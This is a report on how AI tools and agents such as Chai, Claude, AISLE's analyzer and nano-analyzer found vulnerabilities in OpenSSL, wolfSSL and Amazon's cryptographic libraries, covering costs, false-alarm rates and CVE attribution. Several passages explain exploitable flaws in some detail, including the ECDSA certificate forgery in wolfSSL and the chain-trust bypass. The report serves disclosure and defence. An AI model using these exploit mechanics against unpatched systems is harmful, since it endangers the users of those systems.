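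Some disagreements are ambiguities, where the standard allows either behaviour or a maintainer has chosen one deliberately. Earlier differential testing usually stopped there. Chai records the ambiguity and looks for applications that rely on the stricter behaviour, using a dependency graph (a map of which software uses which libraries) built from 50,000 important open-source repositories. An agent checks each affected application for that one problem and, if the application seems vulnerable, tries to demonstrate an attack.

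One such ambiguity is in the Base64 encoding of a JWT. Each Base64 character holds 6 bits. A 32-byte signature has 256 bits and needs 43 characters, which hold 258, so the last 2 bits are spare. A lenient library ignores them, so four different strings count as the same signature. This is harmless unless an application cancels tokens by listing their exact text. Villa and colleagues showed that in one open-source application, a cancelled token worked again after they changed the spare bits.

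The researchers tested Chai's search with 1,500 inputs per standard. For X.509, Chai found 147 distinct patterns of disagreement for $52.50. The best earlier tool, MLCerts, found 73 with about 500,000 certificates at roughly ten times the cost. Chai was the only tool in the comparison to find 132 of its 147 patterns, but it missed 43 that MLCerts found. Chai also found the most patterns for JWT (50) and SAML (17).

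Most of these patterns are not vulnerabilities. The researchers confirmed all 16 library flaws listed in the paper: five for X.509, ten for JWT and one for SAML. The abstract reports over 100 vulnerabilities, but most of these are findings in applications. The researchers traced two ambiguities to 300 important projects, and agents produced demonstrations for 159 of them. People were still checking those demonstrations, so the total could change considerably.

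People also build the connections to each library, with help from a coding agent, and review and edit every report before it goes out. Each disclosure takes them two to five hours.

Villa and colleagues also asked two general-purpose coding agents to find two certificate-checking flaws, one of them critical, that Chai had found in the wolfSSL library. Without a hint, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found the easier flaw in 10 of 10 runs according to the paper's table, or 7 of 10 according to its text. It found the subtler one once in 30 runs. Codex, running GPT-5.5, found neither in 30 runs. The test favours Chai because the researchers chose flaws it had already found. They did not count the flaws that reading the code would reveal but comparing libraries would miss. Chai cannot detect a mistake that every library shares, and it needs at least two implementations of the same standard.

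### Four ways to look for logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's implicit rules without causing a visible failure. The test used 21 bugs that developers had already fixed: nine in the SQLite database, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli (Pogorelec, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026).

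The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unpatched code and had to submit an input that gave different results before and after the fix. It had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. In half the trials, it also received the rule that the bug broke.

| Method | How it works | Found from code alone | Found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | The model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
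| Informal correctness proof | The model tries to prove that the code is correct and treats each failure of the proof as a possible bug | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | An engine treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that break a rule | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | The model supplies checks, and a fuzzer generates inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The model found even the 13 bugs counted under symbolic execution while reading the source, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

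Code review nearly doubled its score when the model received the rule, which suggests that working out the rule is a large part of the difficulty. The gap between code review and informal proofs is too small to mean much with only 21 bugs. The test contained only logic bugs, which put fuzzing at a disadvantage, so the result does not show which method is best for memory errors. None of the four projects is a cryptographic library, and a grader that compares outputs would not detect a timing side channel.

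Newer models did much better at code review. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models recalled some of the old bugs, so memory may explain part of the gain. The tests also turned up 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already known or fixed. Memory cannot explain the remaining 127, which Anthropic is reporting.

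In separate searches, the same methods found new flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler, and in Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips. The Caliptra flaw let an attacker swap the firmware after the module checked it but before it loaded.

People were still involved in reporting bugs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who is not a Rust expert, asked developers who know the language to verify a finding before he filed it. He held back other candidates until someone could check them.

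### What AISLE has disclosed

AISLE, a security company, has found many of OpenSSL's recent vulnerabilities with its own AI system, but it has published little about how the system works. AISLE says it uses different models for different tasks, such as broad scanning, detailed analysis and removing false alarms. TechRadar adds that the system takes context into account and gives each potential threat a priority score.

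For the 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, AISLE sent steps to reproduce each problem, an analysis of its cause and a proposed patch. OpenSSL's maintainers validated the findings and used AISLE's fixes directly for five of them. AISLE's staff choose the system's targets and, for prominent projects, review its reports and fixes. OpenSSL now also uses AISLE's system to check proposed changes. According to AISLE, a maintainer tags the analyzer in a comment, and the team discusses its findings.

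In announcing its OpenSSL findings, AISLE did not name the models it used or say how many candidates it rejected, what the search cost or how many hours people spent. The company says its approach costs a fraction of what the most powerful models do, but outsiders cannot check this without those figures. On a product page, *The Sovereign AI Vulnerability Management Platform*, AISLE advertises that 91% of its findings are real.

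AISLE has published the code of a much simpler tool, nano-analyzer. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how the tool first has a cheap model write a short briefing on each file, noting where untrusted data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. The tool then sends a second request to find bugs and tries to rule out each finding in several rounds of review. It can search the code for text but cannot run the code, and it has no open-ended loop, so it is not an agent in the full sense.

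Fort used it to scan about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD operating system's kernel in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the tool's own review. His team looked closely at the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several real bugs. Model fees for this scan, a second one of OpenBSD and all the benchmarks came to less than $100, not counting people's time.

On one OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found earlier, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs, but the smaller mini and nano versions succeeded in only one of three. Fort chose that flaw because the prototype detected it most reliably, and he expects the prototype to miss many of AISLE's other findings. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what the company's main system can do.

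### Agents and fuzzers compared

| | Fuzzers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A crash, a sanitizer report or a check written in advance | A rule that the agent works out, preferably confirmed by a test or another library |
| Cost | Very little per input, but someone must first write a target | About $2 to $6 per run in the wolfSSL test, plus hours of human work per report |
| False alarms | From about 20% to over 99% of crashes with AI-written targets, depending on the system | About 9% in a checked sample of Mythos Preview's findings; unknown for many systems |
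| Reproducibility | The saved input usually causes the same crash again | Another run may miss the flaw, but anyone can rerun a working test |

The 9% false-alarm rate comes from six security firms that reviewed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 1,587. The firms were part of Anthropic's program, and Help Net Security points out that no human has checked most of the model's findings. False-alarm rates also depend on how many candidates are discarded before reporting. A firm that discards nine doubtful candidates for each one it reports can have a low rate and still spend most of its time on false alarms.

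One failed run is weak evidence that an agent cannot find a flaw. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running nano-analyzer with two other models on part of FreeBSD. Both seemed to miss a known vulnerability at first, but a second run gave a different result. If an agent finds a flaw with probability p in each independent run, its chance of finding it at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Claude Code found the subtler wolfSSL flaw once in 30 runs, so a 90% chance of finding it would take about 68 runs and cost around $280 at that test's average price. This estimate is very rough because it relies on a single success, but repeated runs are affordable. People's time is likely to be a bigger constraint than money, because each extra run can also produce new false alarms.

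Agents can also work with fuzzers. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a loop in which a language model writes down its assumptions about the code and a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate them. The fuzzer can then check for more than crashes, and it tests the assumptions without relying on the model's judgement.

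## What have AI tools found in OpenSSL since 2025?

OpenSSL published nine CVEs in 2024 and six in 2025. Between January and 23 November 2026, it published at least 70. Of the at least 73 flaws published since September 2025, sources attribute the discovery of at least 21 to AI. The true number is probably higher, but it can't be determined from public records because OpenSSL credits people and their employers but seldom names their tools.

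### The release record

The last column of this table counts the flaws that, according to a source, AI found or helped to find. A zero means only that no source reports AI involvement.

| Published | CVEs | Highest severity | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 3 | Moderate | 3 (AISLE's system) |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | High | 12 (AISLE's system) |
| March 2026 | 1 | Low | 0 |
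| 7 April 2026 | 7 | Moderate | 5 (AISLE's system) |
| 9 June 2026 | 18 | High | 1 (Claude) |
| 5, 13 and 25 August 2026 | 11 | Moderate | 0 |
| 29 September 2026 | 13 or 14 | High | 0 |
| 10 and 17 November 2026 | 8 | Low | 0 |

The totals depend on which OpenSSL list is used. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities* covers all versions, while the list for a single release series leaves out flaws that do not affect it. Of June's 18 flaws, 17 affect version 3.6 and 15 affect version 3.5. The September and November figures come from the 3.5 list, so they are minimums. RodHat (2026), in *OpenSSL 4.0.3 patches 14 CVEs*, counts one more flaw for September than that list does. The extra flaw may be a use-after-free in the code that caches certificate extensions, which RodHat mentions but which is not on the 3.5 list.

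OpenSSL published seven new CVEs in April, but version 3.6.2 fixed eight, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSL 3.6.2 lands with eight CVE fixes* (2026). The eighth is CVE-2026-2673, which OpenSSL had published in March.

The table leaves out one reported flaw, a Base64 overflow in OpenSSL from November 2026. None of OpenSSL's eight entries for that month describes such an overflow, so there is no OpenSSL rating to compare with the reports. The nearest entry, CVE-2026-107493, is a use-after-free rather than an overflow, in a function that reads PEM, a text format based on Base64. OpenSSL rated it Low because very few applications are likely to call the function in the dangerous way.

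The table also omits a December discovery about cryptography itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies confirmed their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery concerns algorithms in current use but poses no immediate threat. Patching OpenSSL's code cannot repair such a weakness. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer, post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027.

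### AISLE's counts

AISLE has said it found three of OpenSSL's four flaws from 2025, and has also given the figure as 13 of 14. These can both be correct because the year in a CVE number is the year the number was reserved, which can be earlier than the year the flaw was published.

AISLE found 13 of the 14 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers that OpenSSL had published by 27 January 2026. Three of AISLE's 13 came out in September 2025 and ten in January 2026. Mráz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, credits AISLE's researchers with all ten from January. The one flaw AISLE didn't find, CVE-2025-4575, came out in May 2025. AISLE also found January's other two flaws, which have 2026 numbers, so its total for the two releases is 15.

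Another researcher independently found at least one of the twelve January flaws that AISLE found. Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported CVE-2025-11187 on 11 September 2025, and Hamza, from Metadust, reported it on 14 October. The flaw is in the integrity check for PKCS#12 files. A file can specify the length of the key that OpenSSL derives from the password, and OpenSSL wrote that key into a 64-byte stack buffer without checking that it would fit. OpenSSL rated the flaw Moderate because applications seldom accept such files from untrusted sources.

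After that fix, the length field still lacked a lower limit. In March 2026 Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat reported CVE-2026-34181, the one-byte-key flaw described earlier, and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported the same problem in April. AISLE had found the missing upper limit in the same code, but either its system did not detect the missing lower limit or nobody reported it.

Most of AISLE's January findings were minor. OpenSSL rated eight of the ten with 2025 CVE numbers as Low severity. One is an out-of-bounds write in a line-buffering filter that OpenSSL's TLS code does not use by default. Another made a command-line tool sign only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file. Finding every flaw disclosed in a release is still impressive, since many other people were free to look, but it reflects how many flaws AISLE found more than how dangerous they were.

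AISLE's share fell sharply after April. Its researchers appear in the credits for only three of the 50 flaws from June to November, and other people also reported two of those three. The record does not show whether AISLE searched less, had already found what its system could find, or had more competition.

### The three High-rated flaws

OpenSSL rated three of these flaws High and none Critical. AISLE found the first, and OpenSSL mentions Claude in its credit for the second. No source links the third to AI.

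**CVE-2025-15467.** A CMS message that uses authenticated encryption carries the cipher's settings in front of the ciphertext. One of these settings is the nonce, or IV, which is usually 12 bytes long for AES-GCM. OpenSSL copied the IV into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking its length, so an IV that was too long overwrote the memory after the buffer.

The stack also holds the addresses to which functions return. Overwriting one can crash the program, and sometimes it lets an attacker choose which code runs next. Whether an attacker could do that here depends on the compiler's and operating system's protections.

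Authentication did not protect against this flaw, because OpenSSL had to read the IV before it could check the tag. An attacker did not need a key, only an application that would process the message, such as one that reads encrypted email.

Fort reported the flaw on 14 December 2025. With Igor Ustinov's fix, OpenSSL rejects an overlong IV before copying it. The flaw affected every supported version from 3.0 onwards but not 1.1.1. AddressSanitizer detects this kind of error, so a fuzzer could in principle have found it with a target that fed suitable messages to the decryption code.

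**CVE-2026-45447** is a mistake about which part of a program owns an object. An application calls PKCS7_verify to check a PKCS#7 signature, and can pass in the signed content as a BIO, OpenSSL's object for a stream of data. The application created the BIO and is responsible for freeing it later.

A signed PKCS#7 message lists the hash algorithms that its signers used. OpenSSL (2026) explains that if this list was present but empty, PKCS7_verify could free the application's BIO while the application still had a pointer to it. The application would usually next use that pointer when it tried to free the BIO itself. By then the memory might hold something else, so the result could be a crash, corrupted data or possibly remote code execution.

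The advisory does not explain why an empty list had this effect, but the function's design suggests a reason. PKCS7_verify puts a hashing filter in front of the BIO for each algorithm on the list, then removes and frees the filters when it finishes. An empty list adds no filters, so the application's own BIO is at the front of the chain, and the cleanup code probably freed that instead.

An empty list is unusual but well formed, so a parser should not reject it. The flaw affected every version OpenSSL checked, back to 1.0.2 from 2015. Applications that use the newer CMS functions for the same job were not affected. Ustinov developed this fix too, which makes PKCS7_verify leave the caller's BIO alone.

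OpenSSL credits the report, dated 27 April 2026, to Thai Duong of the security firm Calif.io, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". The credit is unusually explicit, but it leaves unclear whether Claude found the flaw by itself, followed up Duong's suspicion or helped to confirm it.

**CVE-2026-84782.** DTLS sends a long handshake message in pieces and may pause partway through if the network cannot take more data. During the pause, a timer can prompt OpenSSL to resend an earlier message. OpenSSL used one position marker for both messages and did not move it back to the start before resending. It could then send leftover bytes from the paused message, or memory beyond the end of the buffer, to the other side unencrypted. The fix resets the marker and postpones resending until the paused message has been sent.

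This flaw also goes back at least to version 1.0.2. OpenSSL credits Laurent Gaffie of secorizon.com and mentions no tool, so the flaw does not count towards AI's share, though Gaffie may have used AI.

### What the credits reveal about AI

Only one credit among the 50 flaws from June to November names an AI model. Several others give hints of varying strength.

| Credit | Flaws | What it shows about AI |
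|---|---|---|
| Thai Duong, with Claude and Anthropic Research | 1 | It names a model |
| Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits, with OpenAI | 2 | It names an AI company but no model |
| AISLE researchers, alone or with other finders | 3 | It names a company whose product is an AI bug finder |
| Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, alone or with other finders | 7 | It names an employer |

The seven flaws Gaynor reported show why a reporter's employer is weak evidence that AI found a flaw. OpenSSL received all seven reports on 16 and 17 April 2026, the month in which Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. This timing would fit a batch of findings from a model, but a person can also save up findings and send them together. Gaynor knows OpenSSL well and has helped maintain a widely used cryptographic library for Python for years. The credits don't show which explanation is correct.

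OpenSSL's website can omit even a hint that AI was involved in a discovery. The advisory that OpenSSL sent to a security mailing list, Mráz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, credits CVE-2026-14457 and CVE-2026-63073 to Casal "in collaboration with OpenAI", but the website's list names only Casal and Trail of Bits. Someone counting from the website would see no connection with an AI company.

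The second of these is a well-known error in C. OpenSSL's client for CMP, a protocol for managing certificates, used a name supplied by the server as a format string, the template that tells C how to print a message. A server could crash the client by putting formatting commands in that name. Casal reported this on 25 June, Brandon Luo on 22 July, and TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative on 14 August. Only Casal's credit mentions an AI company, but that doesn't show whether the other two used AI.

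Trail of Bits appears in the credits for seven other flaws published between August and November. Casal reported one of them, a CMS flaw, on 29 June, four days after the two he found with OpenAI. His credit for it does not mention OpenAI, perhaps because he found it in separate work or because the mention was left out.

AISLE attributes 20 flaws to its AI system: three from September 2025, twelve from January 2026 and five from April. Adding Duong's gives a lower bound of 21, or a little under 30% of the total. This bound relies on AISLE's own account of how it found its 20. OpenSSL's credits show who reported a flaw, but not what software that person used.

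Counting the other twelve flaws in the table above would raise the figure to 33, or about 45%. That is a reasonable guess at a looser minimum, but it means accepting an affiliation as proof of AI use.

There is no comparable upper bound, because none of the credits shows that a flaw was found without AI. Bhabani Sankar Das is credited on 11 of the 50 flaws since June, more than anyone else, with no employer or tool listed. CVE-2026-54872 has no named finder. One September credit goes to a researcher at "AntAISecurityLab", but that name could mean a laboratory that uses AI for security or one that studies the security of AI. An independent researcher can now run a capable agent for a few dollars, and OpenSSL does not require credits to mention it.

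Adding just one field to each report would improve the record. Finders could use it to state whether they used a model to identify the possible flaw, to confirm it, or not at all. They might not always answer honestly, but they are not currently asked to disclose this in the published credit.

### Why the number of CVEs rose

The most direct evidence comes from OpenSSL's executive director, Caswell (2026), who writes in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. He links the increase to AI tools that scan source code but does not estimate how many of the reports involved AI. He has a reason to stress the burden, since he is arguing for more funding for open-source maintainers, but the increase in published flaws makes his figures credible.

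According to Caswell, OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, and 43 resulted in a CVE. His article appeared on 2 October, but he probably collected the figures before the advisory of 25 August, because OpenSSL published exactly 43 CVEs from 30 September 2025 to 13 August 2026. That advisory added nine more, and September added at least another 13.

Caswell puts the success rate at about one in ten reports. That probably understates how often reporters were right, because several people often find the same flaw. June's 18 CVEs came from at least 29 reports. If Caswell's 43 is a count of CVEs, as the match suggests, many of the other reports described real flaws that someone else had already reported. He notes that OpenSSL still has to read and answer every report, and that proving a suspected flaw harmless can take longer than confirming a real one.

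Duplicate reports suggest that more people are searching OpenSSL for flaws. Of the ten flaws disclosed in January with 2025 CVE numbers, only one had a second, independent finder. In June it was six of 18, and in the advisory of 25 August it was four of nine. Groups at the University of Illinois, AISLE and Nvidia all reported CVE-2026-35188, a memory error in certificate-status checking, within two weeks in March. Between March and May, OpenSSL received four separate reports of CVE-2026-34182, a flaw that lets attackers forge CMS messages.

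People using similar models are likely to find the same easy flaws first and miss the same difficult ones, so duplicate reports do not show that OpenSSL is running out of flaws. Heavy overlap would suggest that few remained if searchers worked independently and every flaw were equally easy to find.

The age of the affected code also suggests more searching. Of the 50 flaws published from June to November, 14 affect version 1.1.1, released in 2018, or an earlier version. Another nine affect version 3.0, released in 2021. Those 23 flaws existed for years before anyone reported them, so a recent decline in the quality of OpenSSL's code cannot explain them.

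New code explains part of the increase in flaws. Thirteen of the 50 flaws are in OpenSSL's implementation of QUIC, which first appeared in version 3.2 and gained server support in 3.5. Many of the 13 let a remote computer use up a server's memory or processor time. In a typical case, CVE-2026-14456, OpenSSL put no limit on the number of new connections waiting for the application to accept them. The fix sets a default limit of 256.

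The remaining 14 are in other parts of versions released after 3.0, and one of them affects only version 4.0. Features written after 2020 could not have produced CVEs that year. But new code alone does not explain the rise from six CVEs in one year to at least 70 in the next, because much of the QUIC code already existed in 2025.

Counting flaws by publication date exaggerates the jump between those two years. OpenSSL received reports of all ten of the flaws published in January 2026 with 2025 CVE numbers between September and December 2025. Counting by report date would move them into 2025 and make the rise less abrupt, though still large.

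OpenSSL could also have begun to assign CVEs to problems that it once fixed without assigning one. Forty of the 50 recent flaws are rated Low, which is consistent with a lower threshold. It is also consistent with a more thorough search, because the flaws that remain in a mature library tend to need unusual settings or rarely used functions.

OpenSSL's written policy has become stricter about what qualifies for a CVE. It now excludes several kinds of problem, including some that qualified in the past. Caswell's figures also show that most reports to OpenSSL do not lead to a new CVE. Neither Caswell nor the advisories describe a decision to loosen the criteria.

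At least one widely publicized flaw seems not to have received a CVE. The software-security company Mend lists the flaw, called HollowByte, under its own identifier in *WS-2026-0012* (2026). A client could send a header of about 11 bytes declaring a very large message, and OpenSSL would reserve memory for the whole message before any of it arrived. Repeating this could raise the server's memory use, which would stay high until a restart. OpenSSL now reserves memory in steps of at most 16 kilobytes as data arrives, but its vulnerability lists contain no matching entry.

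A month later OpenSSL did assign a CVE to a similar weakness in DTLS, CVE-2026-54874. Small forged records could make one connection hold about 1.7 megabytes, roughly 1,200 times the data the attacker sent. The two cases differ in their details, so they do not prove that OpenSSL applied its policy inconsistently, but they show that a few borderline decisions can change the annual count. However, even if OpenSSL had rejected half of the 40 recent flaws rated Low, it would have published about 50 CVEs in 2026, several times as many as in either of the two previous years.

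## What have AI tools found in other cryptographic libraries?

In 2026, after its work on OpenSSL, AISLE studied two libraries that Amazon maintains, AWS-LC and s2n-tls. AWS-LC is a general-purpose cryptographic library based on code from BoringSSL and OpenSSL, as releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-3337* notes. Some of its primitives have machine-checked proofs. The s2n-tls library handles TLS connections and uses AWS-LC for the cryptography.

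Rogers reports in *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* that AISLE's AI analyzer found 13 issues, eight in AWS-LC and five in s2n-tls. Amazon fixed all of them but treated only three as vulnerabilities: two in AWS-LC, which received CVEs, and one in s2n-tls, which received a GitHub security advisory.

### Amazon's libraries

CVE-2026-3336 is a flaw in AWS-LC's code for PKCS#7 messages. Such a message can have several signers, and the function PKCS7_verify should check that each signer's certificate leads back to a trusted root. The function prepared the certificates in a loop but ran the check after the loop, so it checked only the last one. A message therefore passed if its last signer was trusted, even if the others were not. Fuzzing could not have exposed this because fuzzing builds ignored the result of the check so that the fuzzer could reach the code after it.

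AWS (2026) lists versions 1.41.0 up to, but not including, 1.69.0 as vulnerable. Amazon found a third flaw, CVE-2026-3338, while handling AISLE's reports. It is in the same function and affects the same versions. It let an attacker bypass the signature check itself if the message contained authenticated attributes, which are extra signed fields such as the time of signing. AWS thanks AISLE for the other two CVEs but not for this one, and does not say how Amazon found it.

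CVE-2026-3337 is a timing side channel in AWS-LC's code for AES-CCM, an authenticated cipher mode. The code checked the received tag against the computed one with an ordinary comparison, which stops at the first difference. If the comparison went byte by byte and an attacker could measure exactly when it stopped, the attacker could try values for the first byte until the comparison took slightly longer, then move on to the next byte. A 16-byte tag would take at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for blind guessing. Real measurements are much noisier, and AWS says only that an attacker could potentially learn whether a tag is valid. The fix uses a comparison that always takes the same time.

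This flaw also affected releases of AWS-LC's FIPS module. Some ways of calling AES-CCM were not affected, and for three combinations of settings, AWS advised customers who could not upgrade to call the cipher through a different interface. The severity rating again depends on the CVSS version. *CVE-2026-3337* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives 5.9 (Medium) under version 3 and 8.2 (High) under version 4.

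The s2n-tls advisory concerns protocol parsing in an optional Rust utility called aws-kms-tls-auth. According to Rogers, the utility treated a list's length in bytes as the number of elements when reserving memory. The length field allows values up to 65,535, so if each element took 100 bytes in memory, one field could make the program reserve about 6.5 megabytes. Many such lists could exhaust a server's memory.

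Amazon classed the other ten issues as ordinary bugs, though some of them are memory errors. Two in AWS-LC occurred because the surrounding code was written for hash functions with a fixed output length, while functions such as SHAKE can produce a hash of any length. One caused a division by zero, and the other caused an attempted write past the end of the caller's buffer. A third bug connected one kind of key to a function written for another kind, so the function misread the key's memory.

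Three of the five s2n-tls issues, including the one with the advisory, are in Rust code. Rust prevents most memory errors, but two of the three bugs occur where Rust code passes memory to C. In one, a Rust program could discard a TLS message while the C code still held a pointer to it.

### Claude's findings in wolfSSL

wolfSSL is a C library common in embedded devices. The company behind it, also called wolfSSL, has drawn more AI bug hunters than most. Code Intelligence, a testing company, reported a use-after-free there in the last week of October 2024, days after OpenSSL's advisory on the flaw that Google's machine-written target had found. Its AI agent wrote the fuzz test, and a person only set up the project and typed one command. A wolfSSL developer then challenged the company to find three more. It found two, both of which could write past the end of a heap buffer, as Samarin, in *AI-automated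 Fuzzing Uncovers Two More Vulnerabilities in wolfSSL*, describes. wolfSSL fixed them in April 2025, and its vulnerability list has no entry that matches any of the three.

Anthropic's models produced a larger set of findings in March and April 2026. wolfSSL released version 5.9.1 on 8 April with fixes for 22 CVEs. Sources attribute nine of them to Claude, while wolfSSL attributes eight to Claude Mythos Preview. The company says it was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, none of which had found these flaws.

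The most serious was CVE-2026-5194, which let an attacker forge certificates. It depends on how a library checks a signature made with ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve method. The signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). The library hashes the certificate to a number e, takes the signer's public key Q and a fixed point G on the curve, and computes

R = (e/s)·G + (r/s)·Q

with the divisions done modulo n, the number of points that G generates. It accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of R, reduced modulo n, equals r.

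wolfSSL chose how to hash the certificate from a field in the certificate, and chose the signature method from the issuer's key. It never checked that the two matched. An attacker could therefore label a certificate as signed with Ed25519, a method that does its own hashing. wolfSSL would skip the hash, then pass an empty value to the ECDSA code, which read it as e = 0.

That removes the first term, leaving R = (r/s)·Q. The attacker picks any number k, sets r to the x-coordinate of k·Q (modulo n) and sets s = r/k. Then r/s = k, so R = k·Q and the check succeeds. The attacker needs only Q, which is public. The certificate's contents no longer affect the calculation, so the same signature works for any website name.

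Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* states that Claude discovered the flaw and that Anthropic's security team triaged it. wolfSSL's credit names only Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and does not mention AI. Claude and wolfSSL both rated the flaw Critical. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) lists versions from 3.12.0 up to but not including 5.9.1 as vulnerable if the build also includes EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) or ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method.

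wolfSSL credits the other eight to the security firm Calif.io, in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research. Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, reproduces release notes that cover seven of them, and wolfSSL's own list adds CVE-2026-5479.

| Flaw | What went wrong | wolfSSL's rating |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5466 | The checker for ECCSI, an identity-based signature method, accepted out-of-range numbers, so anyone could forge a signature. | High |
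| CVE-2026-5477 | In an AES-EAX message over 4 GiB, an attacker could replace the first 4 GiB and the tag would still match. | High |
| CVE-2026-5479 | The EVP code for ChaCha20-Poly1305, another authenticated cipher, never compared the tags. | High |
| CVE-2026-5500 | An attacker could cut a PKCS#7 message's tag from 16 bytes to one, so one forgery in 256 would pass. | High |
| CVE-2026-5501 | An attacker with any ordinary certificate from a trusted authority could use it to vouch for a forged one. | High |
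| CVE-2026-5446 | TLS 1.2 connections using the Korean cipher ARIA reused nonces. | Medium |
| CVE-2026-5447 | Converting a certificate could overflow a heap buffer. | High |
| CVE-2026-5503 | A TLS privacy feature could write 255 bytes past the end of a buffer. | High |

Only the last two are memory-safety flaws. Counting CVE-2026-5194, seven of the nine are cryptographic logic flaws, whereas most of the other 13 flaws in the release are memory errors. AI may also have found some of those 13, since wolfSSL mentions many good AI-assisted reports, but the credits for those flaws list only people.

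Claude found some of these flaws without running the code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, on CVE-2026-5479, and *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, on CVE-2026-5446, both describe the discovery as static analysis that nobody had yet reproduced by running the program. wolfSSL accepted both findings. CVE-2026-5479 is a missing comparison, which is visible in the source, and it affected wolfSSL's own QUIC code as well as outside applications. Claude and a security firm rated CVE-2026-5446, a flaw involving the ARIA cipher, as High. wolfSSL rated it Medium, noting that the cipher needs a proprietary library and a special build option.

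### The flaw that Chai found

Chai, the system that compares libraries with one another, found two ways to make wolfSSL accept a false certificate. The more serious is CVE-2026-11310.

A website's certificate usually comes from an intermediate authority, whose own certificate comes from a root that the user's software already trusts. The website sends its certificate and the intermediate's, and the software has to check that the chain reaches a trusted root.

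wolfSSL's function for this, X509_verify_cert, temporarily added each intermediate to its set of trusted issuers, so that it could check whether the intermediate had signed the website's certificate. If the intermediate did not lead to a trusted root, wolfSSL was supposed to remove it and reject the chain. Villa and colleagues traced the failure to the removal step, which looked up the intermediate by an optional label called the Subject Key Identifier. If the certificate had no such label, the lookup found nothing and the intermediate stayed in the trusted set. wolfSSL then tried again, found an apparently trusted issuer and accepted the chain.

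An attacker could therefore create an intermediate certificate without the label, use it to sign a certificate for any name, and have wolfSSL accept both. The flaw affected versions 5.8.4 to 5.9.1, and wolfSSL fixed it in version 5.9.2 in June 2026 with a patch based on the researchers' proposal.

The number of devices at risk is less clear. Villa and colleagues call the flaw critical, and say that wolfSSL's TLS code ships in billions of devices and that the attack needs no unusual configuration. wolfSSL disagrees on the last point. MITRE's *X.509 trust-chain bypass in wolfSSL_X509_verify_cert() via untrusted intermediate anchoring* (2026), a record that wolfSSL supplied, limits the flaw to builds with an optional OpenSSL compatibility layer, and to applications that call this function with intermediate certificates from outside. wolfSSL's normal TLS handshake uses other code and was safe.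 wolfSSL's account is more specific and probably right, so the billions are only a loose upper limit on the number of vulnerable devices. wolfSSL rated the flaw High, but calls it critical for affected applications, such as programs that check signed firmware or email.

In CVE-2026-11999, the same function followed a chain for at most 100 steps by default. If it reached that limit, it reported success as long as the last link it had checked was valid, even if it had not reached a root. An attacker could exploit this simply by supplying a chain longer than the limit. The bug first appeared in version 5.7.4, which also corrected an earlier error in how wolfSSL's compatibility layer checked chains. That fix may have introduced the bug, although wolfSSL does not say so.

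Chai's search cost $1.07 for the first of these flaws and $2.05 for the second. Villa and colleagues stress that Mythos had recently examined wolfSSL without reporting either, though it had found CVE-2026-5501 in the same function. Claude Code later found the chain-length flaw easily, so an agent that reads code can find at least that one. Mythos may not have spent much time there, or may have stopped looking after its first success.

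Chai also found certificate-checking flaws in a TLS library used by a major web browser and in another that ships with major Linux distributions. The researchers are withholding both names while disclosure continues. They tested BoringSSL and GnuTLS, among others, but that does not identify the affected libraries.

### wolfSSL's later releases

wolfSSL 5.9.2 fixed 32 CVEs, a number wolfSSL described as in line with a trend of AI-driven reporting. It thanked teams at Anthropic, Berkeley and Nvidia, among others. In its list of the flaws, wolfSSL does not identify who found most of them, so only Chai's two can be counted as AI-found.

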